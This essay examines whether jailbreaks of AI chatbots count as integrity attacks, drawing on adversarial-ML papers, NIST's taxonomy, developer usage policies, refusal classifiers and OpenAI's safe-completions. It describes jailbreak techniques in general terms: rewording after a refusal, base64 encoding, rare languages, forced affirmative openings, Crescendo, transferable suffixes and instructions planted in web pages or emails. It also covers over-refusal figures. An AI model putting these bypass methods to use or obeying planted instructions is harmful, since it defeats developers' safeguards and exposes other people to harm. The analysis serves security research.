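# Jailbreaks as integrity attacks on a model's intended behavior

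## What jailbreaks, integrity and ground truth mean

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets an AI model to produce output its developer meant it to withhold. Companies that offer chatbots train their models to refuse certain requests, and some also run separate filters over what users ask and what the model answers. These refusals and filters are guardrails. Someone who jailbreaks a model gets past them by typing something, as any user does, without breaking into the company's computers or altering the model.

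A spammer can get a message past a spam filter by respelling the words the filter associates with spam. Similarly, a user might get a chatbot to write ransomware (software that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment) by rewording a request it had refused. Both people alter an input until an automated system lets through what its builders meant it to stop. Security researchers were studying the spam problem years before today's chatbots existed, and it is a standard example of an integrity attack, which makes a machine learning system give wrong outputs that suit the attacker. Researchers disagree about whether the chatbot example is also an integrity attack, partly because "integrity" has more than one technical meaning and partly because what makes an output wrong seems obvious for a spam filter but much less so for a chatbot.

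### What attackers want

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) defines integrity attacks as one category in a scheme for classifying attacks on learning systems. Its running example is an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. An integrity attack causes the system to label intrusions as normal, which are false negatives. An availability attack causes so many errors, both false alarms and missed intrusions, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". For instance, an attacker might get the detector to reject so many legitimate web connections that the administrator switches it off.

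Barreno and colleagues use "attack" only for what someone does to the learning system, and "intrusion" for what someone does to the computers behind it. In their terms, fooling the detector is already an attack, whatever the intruder does next. By analogy, a chatbot user who obtains ransomware code has attacked the chatbot even if they never run the code.

*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) restated integrity and availability as goals of the defender. The integrity goal is to keep attackers from reaching "system assets", and the availability goal is to keep them from interfering with normal operation. False negatives threaten integrity, while false positives, meaning harmless inputs that the system blocks, tend to threaten availability. For example, an unscrupulous merchant may want a filter to treat traffic to a competitor's web store as an intrusion.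 The term "assets" fits an inbox or a company network well, but it is harder to say what asset a jailbreaker reaches, unless the model's abilities count as one.

The scheme also separates attackers by when they act. A spammer can tamper with a filter's training by sending it harmless messages made up of words from a planned spam, so that the filter learns to let those words through. Or the spammer can leave training alone and disguise the spam itself, which Barreno and colleagues call "the shifty spammer". A jailbreak carried out through prompts resembles the second case, because the user acts on a model that has already been trained.

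Researchers now usually call this kind of disguise evasion, which means changing an input to a deployed model so that the model misjudges it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists evasion among the ways to violate the integrity of predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers. For generative AI, which produces text or images, it adds a separate category of misuse.

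Neither the 2006 paper nor the 2010 one includes privacy as a category. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) added it in an earlier paper also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*, to cover attackers who use a system's responses to infer confidential information. They noted that the 2006 scheme had left it out. With privacy added, the categories roughly match information security's triad of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

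### A function that someone intended

In computer security generally, integrity is broader than an absence of false negatives. Under the definition of *system integrity* in NIST's glossary, a system must carry out its "intended function" without impairment, and nobody may have manipulated it without authorization, whether deliberately or by accident. This definition also covers systems that classify nothing, such as a web server, which loses its integrity when an intruder reprograms it to send spam. A spam filter likewise loses its integrity when an attacker trains it to block legitimate mail, although Barreno and colleagues would classify that as an attack on availability.

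The definition refers to an intended function but does not say what that function is. Someone must decide what the system is for before anyone can say that an attacker has impaired it. The same is true of Vassilev and colleagues' wording for predictive AI, where an integrity violation forces a system "to misperform against its intended objectives". A spam filter's objective may fit in one sentence. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) applies NIST's definition first to evasion and then to jailbreaks. There, the intended function is that of the guardrail, which is meant to prevent harmful behavior by the model. This is much harder to specify, because someone must say which behavior counts as harmful.

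Calling a jailbreak "unauthorized" also requires an outside rule. Sending text to a chatbot is the ordinary way to use it, so nothing in the act itself marks a jailbreak as manipulation the developer has not allowed. Developers set this rule by contract. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which binds everyone who uses the company's Claude models, prohibits users from intentionally bypassing guardrails, including by jailbreaking, without the company's prior authorization.

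### Ground truth

Ground truth is the standard of correct output that people use to count a system's errors. In the notation of Barreno and colleagues, each input *x* has a true label *y*, which is 1 if the input is malicious and 0 if it is benign, and the classifier assigns its own label, *f(x)*. A false negative is an input with *y* = 1 and *f(x)* = 0, and a false positive is the reverse. A spammer who evades a filter replaces *x* with a disguised version *x′* that is still spam, so *y* stays at 1 while *f(x′)* drops to 0.

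The filter's own records contain only *f*. If it delivered a thousand messages yesterday, you can't tell from that figure how many were spam. If it delivers more mail than it did last week, it may be under attack, or people may be sending its users more mail. To find the false negatives, someone has to obtain *y* from another source and compare it with *f*. Huang and colleagues make this comparison the last step of their formal game between attacker and defender.

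The early papers mostly take *y* as given. Barreno and colleagues suppose that the defender "has some way to get the true labels", for example by having people label a training set by hand, or by running an input on a test system and observing its effect. Observing the effect is more reliable, since a program that encrypts every file on a test machine is hostile to that machine whatever anyone thinks of it. Spam can't be tested this way, so a person has to label it, and it is unclear how far those labels were a matter of choice.

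For a chatbot, *y* would have to record whether the model should have withheld a given answer. A conversation log can show that the model wrote ransomware, but not that writing it was an error. Barreno and colleagues also limited their analysis to two classes because, they wrote, extending it to more "is not straightforward", and a chatbot's answers do not come in two classes. Asked for ransomware, it might explain in general terms how such programs work, write an outline with the hard parts missing, or write a complete program. Someone must decide which of these answers the model should have withheld before any of them can count as a false negative.

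Developers differ on what counts as a security failure. Qi and colleagues report that many treat their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, as secrets, which attackers then try to extract. Anthropic publishes its own and does not intend to stop users from getting Claude to reveal them, so extracting one from Claude is not a security failure.

### Four places to look for the intention

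If correct output for a chatbot is whatever its developer intended, we need to know where the developer expressed that intention. There are at least four possible places, and they can imply different correct outputs for the same request. Suppose a user pastes in a web application's source code and asks for a list of its security vulnerabilities, which are ordinary flaws that existing tools would also find.

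The usage policy is the set of published rules on what customers may do with the model. Anthropic's policy forbids users to discover vulnerabilities in a system without the owner's authorization, but allows security research that the owner has authorized. The same request to find vulnerabilities in a company's code can therefore comply with the policy if it comes from an employee checking the code for the company, and break it if it comes from a thief who stole the code and wants to get into the company's servers. Whether the request complies depends on facts that may not appear in the conversation.

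A behavior specification describes how the model itself should respond. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, last revised in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as the company's public account of how it wants its models to behave. The earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the document covers the model, not the whole product, and that usage policies complement it. A specification has to work with what the model can see, and OpenAI notes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent. If the employee and the thief write the same thing, they should therefore get the same answer, which for a routine code review is presumably a helpful one.

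A model can also depart from its specification without being attacked. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behavior, and acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully reflect it.

Some developers add classifiers, separate models that screen conversations as they happen, and these need their own rules. Anthropic describes its classifiers as prompted or specially trained Claude models that detect policy violations in real time. For Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic published the "current intended behavior" of the cybersecurity classifiers. This description sorts requests into prohibited uses, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses and benign uses. Dual uses can serve both attackers and defenders. Finding flaws that other tools can already find is a low-risk dual use, and Anthropic expects the classifiers to let many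 such requests through.

If the employee then asked for a working exploit, code that takes advantage of one of the flaws, the request would move into the high-risk group, which the classifiers block. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do such work routinely, but says it cannot yet reliably limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. So the usage policy permits an authorized tester to do something the classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic also blocks high-risk dual uses by default on its Opus and Sonnet models, and in its usage policy it invites people who do this work to apply for adjusted access. The behavior Anthropic intends for a given request can therefore depend on which account sends it.

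The last term is the threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks an input. SpamBayes, a spam filter that Huang and colleagues studied, is a simple example. It scores each word by how often the word has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines these scores into one for the whole message. It compares that score with two thresholds to label the message "spam", "unsure" or "ham" (legitimate mail). If the owner moves a threshold, a message's label can change even though the message and its score stay the same.

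In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic explained that it deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are likely benign, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this extra blocking a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. As a result, the classifiers block "a large fraction" of low-risk dual-use requests, and the employee's code review could easily be among them. Anthropic later reduced the margin in Fable 5's biology safeguards, so that the classifier triggers on many fewer benign requests but still blocks some content that is very likely benign.

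Now suppose the classifier does block the employee, who then rewords the request and gets the list of flaws. The answer is a false negative by the classifier's threshold, which Anthropic set to stop requests that looked like this one, but under the usage policy's rule on security research the answer was fine and the block was the error. Anthropic tells users that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, and it calls the benign requests caught by its margin false positives, even though it set the margin to catch them. If the employee deliberately reworded the request to get past the classifier, that still broke the policy's separate rule against bypassing guardrails, even if the code review itself was innocent.

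## The case that a jailbreak violates integrity

Qi and colleagues argue that a jailbreak is a security failure even when the resulting text is useless. They are replying to critics of jailbreak research, who often point out that jailbreakers get very little, such as naive and impractical instructions for building a bomb. Qi and colleagues distinguish safety, which is about preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, from security, which is about protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The guardrail is a "critical property of the system", so an attacker who breaks it has defeated the system's security.

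People already think about ordinary break-ins this way. If an intruder gets into a payroll server and finds only last year's holiday calendar, the company still has to fix the security hole, because the next intruder may find the salaries. Qi and colleagues likewise expect jailbroken models to do more harm as they become more powerful. They think that studying the guardrail in the abstract now, before the outputs become dangerous, will leave developers better prepared.

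Their distinction also affects how to measure a guardrail. Developers typically collect many examples of prohibited requests and train the model until it rarely complies with them, which lowers the average rate of failure. But attackers choose their requests deliberately, so a failure that ordinary users would trigger once in a million tries can happen every time for someone who knows how to trigger it. Qi and colleagues therefore judge security by the worst case. By their account, a guardrail can prevent accidental harm well and still be insecure.

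The classification might matter in court. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company could be liable for harm if it released a model with no guardrails. But if the company followed best practice and users bypassed the guardrails, the bypass might break the causal link between the company and the harm.

### Success as disobedience

To say that someone has broken a guardrail, we need to specify what the guardrail should have done. *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (Rao, Vashistha and colleagues, 2023) bases this on the developers' intent, and defines an attack as a malicious and deliberate attempt to make a model depart from it. In one example, a company builds a translation app by instructing a language model to translate English sentences into Spanish. A user then types a request for the Hindi translation of "Hello". The model should translate that whole request into Spanish.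 If it answers in Hindi, Rao and colleagues count this as a successful jailbreak, although a Hindi greeting can't hurt anyone.

This is broader than the usual meaning of jailbreak. The developer here is the company that wrote the app's instructions, which may not be the company that trained the model, and no safety rule forbids Hindi greetings. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) would call the example direct prompt injection, in which a user gets a model to do something that its safety rules permit but that conflicts with higher-priority instructions. It reserves "jailbreaking" for requests that the safety rules exclude.

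Rao and colleagues test for success in two ways. A property test checks whether the output still follows the developer's task, for instance by running a program that identifies its language. An intent test checks whether the attacker got what they wanted. The results can differ, because an attack meant to extract the app's instructions might only make the model return nothing. Human annotators reviewed 800 attempts against four models and found that one of them, OPT, departed from its task in 58% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 11%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. The larger figure in each pair is the relevant one for integrity because it counts every departure from what the developer intended, including those that didn't achieve the attacker's goal.

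Even with tasks this simple, annotators found it hard to agree on what counted as a departure. Their agreement was 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The automatic checks did worse. Rao and colleagues' simple programs disagreed with GPT-4, acting as a judge, on about 39% of outputs. The jailbreaks sometimes worked on GPT-4 while it was judging them.

### Who has taken up the view

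Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the integrity view explicit in *From Models to Services*, which sets out six security goals for AI models sold as cloud services. One goal, "behavioral integrity", requires the model to follow the provider's policy and to respect the order of precedence between developers' and users' instructions. Jailbreaks are their first example of a violation. They coded 120 studies of attacks, defenses and measurements, of which 44.2% concerned behavioral integrity. The true share in the field is probably higher, because they included only representative studies on this goal but tried to cover most of the other goals fully.

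Zhou and colleagues also list the model's behavior as an asset, next to its weights and its users' data. They use "behavior" to mean the set of policies the model should follow, including its policies on refusal. This suggests that the asset a jailbreaker reaches is the model's behavior. The provider has promised that the model will refuse certain requests, and the jailbreaker prevents the provider from keeping that promise.

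Other authors use "integrity" more loosely. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, write that jailbreaks lead to outputs that compromise the integrity of language models, but their taxonomy is about why safety training fails and does not depend on the term. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) says that jailbreaks undermine the integrity and trustworthiness of the data a model produces. That seems a poor fit. Data loses its integrity when someone alters it without authorization, but a jailbroken model may produce an accurate, unaltered recipe that the developer did not want it to produce at all.

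Not everyone classifies jailbreaks as integrity violations. NIST's taxonomy puts misuse of generative AI in its own category. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintentional failures to safety and intentional attacks to security, which seems to make every jailbreak a security matter. Yet it also says that whether a given misuse is a safety or a security failure is a hard question.

### From a policy to a false negative

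The integrity view can be written in the same notation as spam filtering. Suppose a developer's policy gives every request *x* a label *y(x)*, which is 1 if the model should withhold an answer and 0 if it may give one. For now, the policy can be any document in which a developer states its intentions. The guardrail's decision, *f(x)*, is 1 if it blocks the request and 0 if it allows it.

A false positive, often called over-refusal, is a permitted request that the guardrail blocks, and a false negative is a prohibited request that it allows. Suppose the guardrail blocks a prohibited request *x*, so *y(x)* and *f(x)* are both 1. The user rewrites the request as *x′*, and the guardrail allows it, so *f(x′)* = 0. If the policy also prohibits answering *x′*, then *y(x′)* is still 1, and the user has deliberately caused a false negative, as a spammer does by disguising a message.

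This only works if *y* and *f* are separate. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* describes an ideal set of objectives that an AI agent may pursue, and treats the model's safety training as an approximation of that set. A jailbreaker exploits the gap between the two. But the paper also says that safety training "defines the boundaries" of the set, which can't be literally true if a jailbreak is an error. If the policy prohibited exactly what the guardrail blocks, the guardrail could never be wrong, and a successful jailbreak would be an allowed request.

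Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 requests, and its policy prohibits 100 of them. As first written, 2 of the prohibited requests get through. The guardrail also blocks 45 of the 900 permitted requests. The people who sent the prohibited requests then reword them, and 60 get through. The last row of the table shows a different attack, which makes the chatbot refuse most of what it should answer.

| Situation | False negatives (of 100 prohibited) | False positives (of 900 permitted) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) |
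|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 2 | 45 | 953 |
| Prohibited requests reworded | 60 | 45 | 895 |
| Attack that causes mass refusals | 2 | 600 | 398 |

Rewording leaves the false positives at 45 because neither the guardrail nor the permitted requests have changed. Overall accuracy falls only from 95.3% to 89.5% because most of the traffic is harmless. A developer who tracked only accuracy might think the guardrail was still working fairly well, even though it now misses most of the requests it should block. The developer could make the guardrail stricter to reduce the 60 false negatives, but it would then probably block more than 45 permitted requests.

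The mass refusals are a different kind of attack, which Barreno and colleagues would class as an attack on availability. No prohibited answer gets out, but the chatbot becomes nearly useless. A user who gets a chatbot to refuse their own questions mostly inconveniences themselves, so an attacker who wants to affect other people has to reach them some other way, such as by planting text in documents that the chatbot reads on their behalf.

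Some newer definitions make this distinction less clear. Rao and colleagues count denial of service as a possible aim of a jailbreaker. Zhou and colleagues have a separate goal for availability, but it concerns keeping the service responsive and its costs bounded. A chatbot that promptly refuses every request meets that goal but presumably violates a policy that requires it to help. Behavioral integrity, like NIST's definition of system integrity, can therefore cover both attacks in the table. The older idea of an integrity attack covers only the rewording, but a jailbreak is a violation in either sense.

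Real benchmarks make the same comparison as the first two rows. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) first records how often a system gives violating responses to unmodified hazardous "seed prompts". It then transforms the prompts and measures whether the system's behavior gets worse. A written assessment standard determines which responses count as violations, as the policy does in the example.

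### A classifier inside the model

When a developer runs a separate filter, *f* is an actual program with its own output. It's less obvious that a model trained to refuse contains an *f*, because we only see the model produce text. Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Targeting Alignment* that safety training embeds a classifier in the model, which sorts requests into safe and unsafe before the model answers. They describe a jailbreak as a false negative of this classifier and over-refusal as a false positive.

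They looked for it in five small chat models whose weights are public: Llama 2, Qwen 2.5, Granite and two versions of Gemma. They gave each model safe and unsafe requests and recorded which ones it refused. Then they took the model's internal representation of each request after only some of its layers, and trained a very simple classifier to predict from it whether the full model would refuse, even when the model's decision was wrong. With as little as 20% of the layers, the best classifiers reached an F1 score above 80%. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100% is perfect agreement. The representations of refused and accepted requests were also further apart in the middle of the network than at the end, which suggests that the model does much of the sorting well before it writes anything.

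The study counted both kinds of error in real models. On one dataset, Llama 2 complied with 2 of 520 unsafe requests and refused 72 of 520 safe ones. On another, designed to provoke over-refusal, it complied with 1 of 500 unsafe requests and refused 208 of 500 safe ones. Qwen 2.5 was less cautious on the first dataset, complying with 7 unsafe requests and refusing 21 safe ones. The researchers then used an automated search to alter the unsafe requests in that dataset. Llama 2 complied with 22% of the altered requests and Qwen 2.5 with 94%, so a jump from 2% to 60% is realistic.

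Predicting a refusal from the early layers doesn't prove that the model uses the same information to decide. Attacks provide better evidence. When Noirot Ferrand and colleagues altered requests to fool a classifier built from half of Llama 2, about 70% of the successful alterations also fooled the complete model. That is hard to explain if the extracted classifier has nothing to do with the model's own decision. However, inputs that fooled the model did not reliably fool classifiers built from less than half of it. The researchers concluded that these smaller classifiers do not represent the safety classifier, even though they match it well on ordinary requests. The method also assumes that the first piece of text a model generates reveals whether it will refuse, which is less certain for newer models that reason at length before answering.

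*Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026) supports the idea that refusal has a location within a model. It transplanted parts of safety-trained models into the corresponding base models, which had not had that training, to see which parts brought refusal with them. Refusal depended largely on the weights of the MLPs, the components that process each position in the text separately, and especially on those in the middle layers. Because this experiment changes the model, it gives more direct evidence about causes than predicting refusals from the outside does. However, adding more transplanted blocks did not always add more refusal, and some selections of MLP blocks worked better than all of them together. Refusal may therefore be concentrated in some parts of the model rather than contained in a single component.

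All of this is evidence about *f*. A researcher could map every weight involved in a refusal and still not know whether the model should have refused. For their counts, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues took the labels "safe" and "unsafe" from the datasets. Where safe examples were missing, they had a language model rewrite each unsafe request as a safe one with the same structure, and checked the results by hand. For example, changing a few words turned a request for a script that exploits vulnerabilities into a request for one that identifies them and helps fix them, which changed the correct label from "unsafe" to "safe".

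### When rewording changes the right answer

That example is awkward for the integrity view, which assumes that a prohibited request is still prohibited after the user rewrites it. Researchers who attack image classifiers make a similar assumption, but they protect it by limiting how much each pixel may change, for instance to 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after changes that small, so a classifier that now labels it a dog is wrong. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Position* that replacing the cat with an actual dog would not be an interesting attack. Jailbreak researchers set no comparable limit. A user can rewrite every word of a request and add pages of context, and nothing guarantees that the policy still prohibits the result.

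Often the label clearly stays the same. A user who asks for ransomware more politely is still asking for ransomware. But if the user responds to a refusal by asking a different question, such as how ransomware works in general, the policy may well allow an answer, and a model that gives one has not made a mistake.

Jailbreaks that add context are a harder case. The thief who has stolen a company's code and wants a list of its vulnerabilities might falsely claim to work for the company. Because the claim is false, the usage policy would still prohibit the request, but the behavior specification might tell the model to help if the claim is plausible. The user would then have broken the usage policy even though the model followed its specification exactly.

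Since an honest employee could send the same message as the thief, the label the usage policy assigns can't depend on the text alone. It would have to be something like *y(x, u)*, where *x* is the text and *u* stands for facts about the user that the model can't check. A guardrail that receives only *x* must treat the thief and the employee alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. It seems strained to say that the thief has impaired the guardrail when no guardrail could have done better with the same information.

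Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, avoid the problem by definition. In their formal account, an attacker transforms a harmful request that the model would normally refuse. A judge then decides whether the model's response fulfills the malicious intent of the original request. The judge never sees the transformed version, because it may have changed too much for the judge to recognize that intent. In effect, the request keeps its original label regardless of how the attacker rewrote it.

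This definition works in an experiment, where the researchers chose the original request and know its purpose. A developer looking at real conversations may have only the reworded version. The definition can also count proper answers as jailbreaks. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write ransomware, and the user then asks for a program to encrypt their own backups. The resulting code might be usable as ransomware, and a judge comparing it with the first request could reasonably call the attack successful. But a policy that allows people to encrypt their backups would allow the same answer to anyone else who asked.

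### Judging the answer instead

Another option is to label the response *r* instead of the request, with *y(r)* = 1 if the policy prohibits that output. Rando and colleagues argue that the safety property in a jailbreak is "independent of the input", because a model should never generate harmful content, whatever the user types. A jailbreak is then any input that produces a prohibited output, whether or not it faithfully rewords another input. A model that writes working ransomware has failed even if the request looked innocent.

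This reply removes the need to compare two requests, but it makes the argument depend entirely on how a prohibited output is defined. Rando and colleagues themselves stress that "harmful" has no formal definition, and that success has become subjective because attackers no longer aim for a simple misclassification. Peláez-González and colleagues note that training on human preferences has no predefined correct answer, and that people may like several answers equally. The lack of a single correct answer matters less here, since a claim about integrity needs only a boundary around the prohibited answers.

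The input also matters in some cases. Rando and colleagues mention a user who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is as harmful as any other copy of the text, yet the user has learned nothing and exposed no meaningful new weakness. An authorized tester and a thief can also receive identical exploit code, though the model should have refused only the thief. Judging outputs works best for material that a developer would withhold from everyone.

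OpenAI moved partway in this direction when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write that the company had previously trained its models to decide from the prompt whether to comply fully or refuse outright. They show how brittle this was with two prompts that asked for the same details about igniting a firework material. The earlier model o3 answered one in full and refused the other, whose wording sounded slightly more malicious. Someone could defend both decisions if the label belongs to the request, by arguing that the prompts implied different intentions, but if it belongs to the output, o3 must have been wrong at least once, because both prompts asked for the same information.

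The newer method, which OpenAI calls safe-completions, begins by training the model on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model produces responses and receives a score for each. One scoring model rates how well the response complies with the content policy, *s*, and another rates how helpful it is, *h*, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

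*r* = *h* × *s*

Suppose a complete answer to a borderline question is fully helpful but seriously violates the policy, so that *h* = 1 and *s* = 0. The reward *r* is then 0. A general answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 earns 0.6, and a bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 earns 0.1. The model therefore learns to help as much as it can without breaking the policy.

OpenAI changed the policy on illicit behavior at the same time. Whether an answer was allowed used to depend on whether the user's prompt sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. For example, a broad overview of how car thieves operate is now acceptable. In the terms used above, OpenAI had changed *y* as well as *f*, so some answers that would have been errors under the old policy became correct.

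OpenAI compared the two approaches on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's rate of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so OpenAI also trained a pair of models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, safe-completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on malicious ones. On a sample of 2,000 prompts, human reviewers who had not seen the policy rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers and 85% of o3's as safe.

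When the newer model did fail, its answers tended to be less harmful. On a set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of its unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A simple count of false negatives would miss this improvement, because it treats a vague hint and a complete set of instructions as the same error. The 9,000 prompts, however, were a sample of ordinary traffic, so they measure average behavior and provide little evidence of how well the model would resist the determined attacker whom Qi and colleagues have in mind.

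The input still matters under safe-completions. Both scoring models take the prompt as input along with the response, and under the new policy the model must still refuse anyone who expresses a clear intent to cause harm, even if they want only general information that the policy would otherwise allow. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a user who says they want to blow up a building. Suppose this user starts a new conversation and asks only for the general information, without mentioning the building. The policy now allows an answer, so giving one doesn't count as a false negative. But the user still wants to blow up the building, and has got past a refusal by rewording the request.

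## The case for a separate category of misuse

The user who conceals a plan to blow up a building has got around a refusal, even though the policy allows the answer they receive. With NIST's taxonomy, we can classify this without first deciding whether the model made an error. For generative AI, the taxonomy keeps the attacker goals of violating availability, integrity and privacy, and adds a fourth, getting around limits on how people may use a system, which includes jailbreaks.

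### From abuse to misuse enablement

The taxonomy's 2023 edition, which NIST published in January 2024, called the fourth goal "abuse". It defined an abuse violation as one in which an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives", for instance by having the system write hate speech or malicious code. A user who typed a prompt to get past a model's safeguards for such a purpose was carrying out a jailbreak.

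This definition is very broad, since nearly every attacker has objectives of their own. If someone hid instructions in a web page to make a chatbot summarize it wrongly, the 2023 edition counted the attack under both integrity and abuse. It also classed as abuse an experiment in which researchers got Microsoft's Bing Chat to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, though that looks more like an ordinary integrity attack.

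In the March 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues replaced abuse with "misuse enablement". An attacker has this goal if they deliberately circumvent the owner's technical restrictions on a system's use, such as those meant to prevent outputs that could harm other people. Wrong summaries now appear only under integrity, as do malicious emails that instruct an AI email assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contacts. The earlier edition had treated those emails as abuse.

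The new definition applies only when there is a restriction to circumvent. Asking a model with no guardrails to write a phishing email could count as an abuse violation under the 2023 edition, but not under the 2025 definition, however much harm the email does. The new category can also include harmless outputs, because preventing harm is only one possible purpose of a restriction. If a bank's system prompt limits its chatbot to questions about accounts, a customer who tricks it into writing a poem has arguably circumvented a restriction on its use.

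The 2025 edition is still the latest final version. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues released a draft of a newer edition on November 9, 2026, and it is open for comment until December 18. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on attacks against agentic systems, which can take actions as well as write text. The draft also has a new index for those attacks.

### Two definitions that overlap

The 2025 edition defines an integrity violation, for both generative and predictive AI, as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce output that serves the attacker's objective. On its own, this definition seems to cover jailbreaks. If a developer trains a chatbot to refuse requests for ransomware, refusing them is presumably one of its intended objectives, and the ransomware is what the attacker wanted. The two definitions also don't make the categories exclusive. The taxonomy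 lists some attacks more than once because the same technique can serve different goals.

The separation makes more sense given how Vassilev and colleagues explain integrity. Users and businesses rely on AI systems for tasks like research, they write, and an attacker can turn this trust against them. On this account, a system's objectives are the jobs it does for its users, while restrictions limit which jobs users may give it. A truck whose driver has disabled the speed limiter still goes where the driver steers it, unlike a truck whose steering someone else has tampered with.

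Qi and colleagues, who focus on the guardrail's function, could reply that a disabled speed limiter no longer performs its own function. So part of the disagreement is about which system we mean. A jailbreak defeats the guardrail, but the chatbot as a whole may work as well as ever for the person using it.

The 2025 edition's terms can be misleading. Its index entry for "misaligned outputs", listed under integrity, refers to a section on indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads, although the name also seems to describe what jailbreaks produce. That section includes jailbreaking among the techniques a third party can use, even though the glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user. Apparently the attacker's goal determines the category, so the same technique enables misuse when a user wants prohibited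 text and violates integrity when an outsider wants to mislead the user.

### Reasons to keep them apart

In a jailbreak, the user is normally the attacker and any victims are usually people outside the conversation, whereas a spammer is an outsider whose victim is the person using the spam filter. The difference affects how a developer can respond. Vassilev and colleagues suggest banning users whose intentions appear malicious, and say that verifying users' identities may make bans more effective. But if an assistant has followed instructions hidden in a web page, banning its user would punish the victim. The designer might instead filter instructions out of web pages, or use several models with different permissions, so that the one reading the page can't do much damage.

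Some defenses against misuse don't involve the attacked model. For example, software companies can use AI to find and fix their own vulnerabilities before someone uses a jailbroken model to exploit them. This makes the jailbreak less dangerous but doesn't strengthen the model's guardrail, so it would be strange to say it restores the model's integrity.

Another reason is that a jailbroken model may be doing what the user asked, and doing it well. A false summary is bad under any policy, but a working ransomware program is a good response to a request for ransomware, except that the developer prohibited it. Vassilev and colleagues explain that early training on huge amounts of data gives a model many abilities, including some its developer doesn't want. Further training curbs these, and attackers then try to "recover or re-enable" them.

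This argument works better for some jailbreaks than for others. Suppose a user encodes a request in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The model may be able to read the request because of its general training, yet fail to refuse it because its safety training contained nothing similar. This failure, called mismatched generalization, closely resembles evading a spam filter, because the guardrail fails to detect what it was built to stop.

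Other jailbreaks exploit competing objectives. A user might tell the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic confirmation, so that its tendency to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. The model might represent the request as dangerous and answer it anyway. This failure of the guardrail is harder to describe as a misclassification.

Vassilev and colleagues give another reason for the separate category. Developers restrict different things, but attackers can often use the same techniques against different models and for different kinds of misuse. A taxonomy can therefore describe the techniques "without specificity" about which misuse each developer wants to prevent. For example, researchers have found strings of text that, when added to a request, make a model respond affirmatively regardless of the rest of the request. Some of these strings also work on models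 other than the one they were designed for.

As a standards institute, NIST needs terms that companies can use even when they disagree about what a chatbot should say. If one company allows sexually explicit fiction and another prohibits it, NIST can classify a trick for getting it from the second company's model without deciding which company is right.

### Whether the category needs a ground truth

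NIST doesn't have to choose the restrictions, but someone has to know what they are to identify an actual case of misuse enablement. None of the techniques is an attack in itself. The 2025 edition lists translating a prompt into a less common language as one way to get past safety training, but someone who asks for a soup recipe in Zulu may speak Zulu. A programmer who pastes in base64 may want help decoding it. These become circumvention only if the owner meant to restrict the request. In the notation used for spam filters, the taxonomy still requires a *y*, although each owner can choose it.

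Crescendo is an attack that starts with seemingly harmless messages and leads the model step by step towards a prohibited answer. The conversation may contain no single message that anyone would call an attack, so an observer has to judge where it ended up. Automated searches for jailbreaks have the same problem. In one common setup, an attacking model writes prompts, a target model answers them, and a judge decides whether the answers are harmful. Some searches instead look for answers that begin with a word like "Sure", which indicates that the model may have complied but doesn't show whether it should have refused.

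Perhaps we could avoid the problem by taking "technical restrictions" literally, to mean whatever the guardrail blocks. The employee who deliberately reworded an authorized code review request after a classifier's safety margin blocked it would then be engaged in misuse enablement, because they circumvented a restriction that the owner had imposed. This result is clearer than under the integrity view, where the answer was an error by the classifier's threshold but not by the usage policy. Still, "misuse" is an odd name for a code review that the policy permits.

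The literal reading also fails for the same reason that a policy can't simply be whatever the guardrail blocks. The guardrail let the reworded request through, so on this reading the employee circumvented nothing. Vassilev and colleagues seem to mean more than this when they write of restrictions "designed to prevent" certain outputs.

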